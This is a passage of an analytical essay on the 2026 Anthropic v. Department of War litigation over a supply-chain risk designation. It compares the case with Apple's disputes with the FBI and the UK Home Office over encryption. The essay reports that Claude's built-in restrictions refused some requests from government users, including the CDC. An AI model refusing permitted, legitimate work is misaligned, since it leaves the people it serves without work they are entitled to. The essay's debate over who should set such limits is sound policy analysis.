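The appeals court had already sided with the government in April, when it refused to suspend the other designation. The judges said Anthropic faced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to MeriTalk. They did not want to manage how the department obtained AI technology during a war.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. He relied on Anthropic's open admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks it disapproves of. These restrictions had stopped government users more than once. The dispute about the overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would do what was needed.

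The best-documented refusal in the California case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. In 2025 the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the CDC to fix this, and Lin found no sign that anyone there suspected malice.

The majority therefore treated Anthropic's influence over its own model as a security risk in itself. This is partly reasonable, because a buyer can't read a model's weights to find out what the developer has trained it to refuse, and testing may miss a refusal that appears only in unusual circumstances. But every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. By the same reasoning, a military laboratory could call an inconvenient refusal about pathogens a security risk. The law applies only to what the government buys, so Anthropic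 can still sell the same model to everyone else. Even so, a developer that wants military contracts now has a reason to put fewer safeguards in the weights and more in separate filters that the customer can switch off.

Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. He held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. He thought the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) says it did not receive the formal determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March.

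The government had told the appeals court that Lin's decision was irrelevant because the designations were separate acts under separate statutes, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The statutes' different wording explains part of the conflict between the rulings, because Anthropic fits "any person" much more easily than "adversary". But it doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about motive, since Hegseth made both designations on the same day in the same dispute.

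Judge Karen Henderson dissented, disagreeing with the majority about how the Act defines a supply chain risk. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) lists her among the three judges who issued the April order, so she had not always sided with Anthropic.

Critics of the ruling have focused on the same definition. The technology trade association CCIA argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct now count as a risk and that contractors know less about where they stand. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority used a dictionary for key parts of its reading, when congressional records show that Congress had different threats in mind.

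On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the appeals ruling stands for now. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reports that the case was still open in mid-November. On 20 November Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

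### Apple, the FBI and the British government

Apple has faced two similar demands over security features. In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered a locked iPhone that one of them had used for work. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes and made users wait between guesses. In February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software that removed these protections, so that the FBI could try every passcode by computer. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to do their work.

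Apple could not read the phone, but it could have written the software and signed it so that the phone would accept it. It estimated that six to ten employees could do this in two to four weeks. Apple refused, arguing that the government would then want the software for other phones and that it might leak. The day before a hearing in March, the FBI said that an outside party had offered another way in. It soon had the data and dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. (In a drug case that February, a magistrate in New York had refused to issue a similar order.)

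Apple later introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts iCloud backups with keys held only on the user's own devices. The Record explains that Apple can't read these backups even when it receives a lawful request.

In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gave Apple a secret order called a Technical Capability Notice. According to the civil liberties group Liberty (2026), such a notice can compel a company to change its services so that the authorities can use their surveillance powers. FIPR's *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025) says that Apple's notice covered its users worldwide, and that a company may not reveal such a notice even to the US Congress. The public learned of the order in February from a leak to *The Washington Post*. Later that month, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection,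 its optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud data, to new users in Britain. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, Apple gave existing British users time to turn the feature off.

Apple also challenged the order at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance. In August 2025 the US government announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. But the Home Office issued another notice in the second half of the year, which CyberInsider reports is understood to cover only customers in Britain. The tribunal dismissed Apple's challenge to the first order. Apple filed a new complaint in July 2026, and no decision on it has become public. The British government says that it uses these powers only when necessary and proportionate and that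 they come with legal safeguards, according to CADE's *Apple challenges UK order on access to encrypted iCloud data*.

#### Why being unable to comply helped only in part

A company that can't decrypt its customers' files can't hand over readable copies, even under a warrant. Advanced Data Protection gave Apple this defence, but Apple had designed the feature itself, and the British government had the power to order a different design. Apple could build a way to read the files, withdraw the feature or leave the British market.

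Apple refused to weaken the encryption for everyone and instead withdrew the feature from British users. EFF (2025), an American digital rights group, describes withdrawal as the alternative to creating a backdoor. Users elsewhere kept their protection, but the British government still got much of what it wanted from British users. Apple holds the keys to most ordinary iCloud backups, so the British authorities can now obtain many backups that the feature would have kept from them.

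Anthropic's inability to reach its models after delivery had a similarly limited effect. It refuted the claim that the company could shut a model down in the middle of a battle, but the government then turned to what the company might train into a model before delivery. No developer can prove that it lacks influence at that stage, because it trains the model.

### What a state can threaten that a criminal cannot

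The government's threat against Anthropic kept its force over time, unlike the leverage from stolen files, because a state can easily keep a supplier off its approved list for years. A state can also make other companies apply pressure. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it about the government's measures, and one partner switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Hegseth's ban on all business with military contractors had no legal basis, but it frightened customers for a month before a judge blocked it.

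A state can also change what the law requires of a company. The Defense Production Act might have made it illegal for Anthropic to keep its limits. A British notice can compel a change and forbid the company to disclose it, so users may never learn why a feature became weaker. Internal approval rules that protect an intimidated engineer don't help against such an order, because it is addressed to the company, and its directors must obey it or go to court.

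However, a government, unlike a criminal, may have to explain its demand to a judge. The US government had to hand over its memos and emails, and it lost the California case because of them. The injunction protected Anthropic from many of the measures within weeks. Britain also came under pressure from an ally with an interest in Apple. A government can also sign a contract that a company can enforce, at least in part.

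It is harder to say whether conceding would have protected Anthropic. In the earlier calculation, the value of conceding depends on how much it lowers the chance that the threat is carried out. On Lin's reading of the government's filing, conceding would hardly have lowered that chance. That seems too strong, because Hegseth had offered agreement as the way to avoid the designation, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. But a company that conceded still couldn't have been sure what the department would demand in the next contract. Apple's experience is a reason for caution, because the Home Office issued a second notice after Apple had withdrawn the feature.

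### Who should decide

Supporters of the department appeal to democratic authority. Voters choose the president and Congress, who answer for how the military fights, but nobody elected Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Congress and the courts already limit surveillance and weapons. If those limits are too weak, citizens can press for better laws that bind every supplier, whereas a company's rules bind only that company and may change with its leadership. People who like Anthropic's two limits might object if a supplier with other politics refused to let its model help defend an ally. Soldiers also have to know before an operation whether their equipment will work.

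Supporters of private safeguards reply that a free society doesn't oblige people to help their government do things they consider wrong or unsafe. A developer also knows better than its customers how its model fails, and a warning that Claude is not ready to choose targets is partly an engineering judgment. "Lawful" may be a weak limit when the law is older than the technology and officials interpret it in secret. In *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two civil liberties groups, asked to file a brief supporting Anthropic. If the state can badly damage a company for refusing, others will be slower to speak up about dangers that only they can see. Anthropic similarly warned in its rehearing request that US companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ.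 To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Neither camp's argument would have given anyone much reason to object if the department had simply let the contract lapse. Hegseth said he had plenty of other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to one.

People still dispute whether a company may sell to the military while restricting lawful uses, and whether the government may respond by doing more than taking its business elsewhere. The argument for democratic authority is strongest against the restrictions, because a military that depends on a tool can't let the seller decide unclear cases. It gives much less support to penalties beyond the loss of business, since elected officials can control the armed forces without making a defence contractor stop using Claude for its payroll. The argument for private safeguards is strong against those penalties, but weaker where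 it would have a company's executives interpret surveillance law for a government that has courts and a legislature to do so.

Both limits in the Anthropic dispute restricted what the government could do, rather than protecting against dangerous use by the public, so the demand was closer to an exemption for one powerful customer than to removing a filter for everyone. Governments have their own reasons to want public safeguards kept, as the American debate over foreign access to Anthropic's models showed that year.
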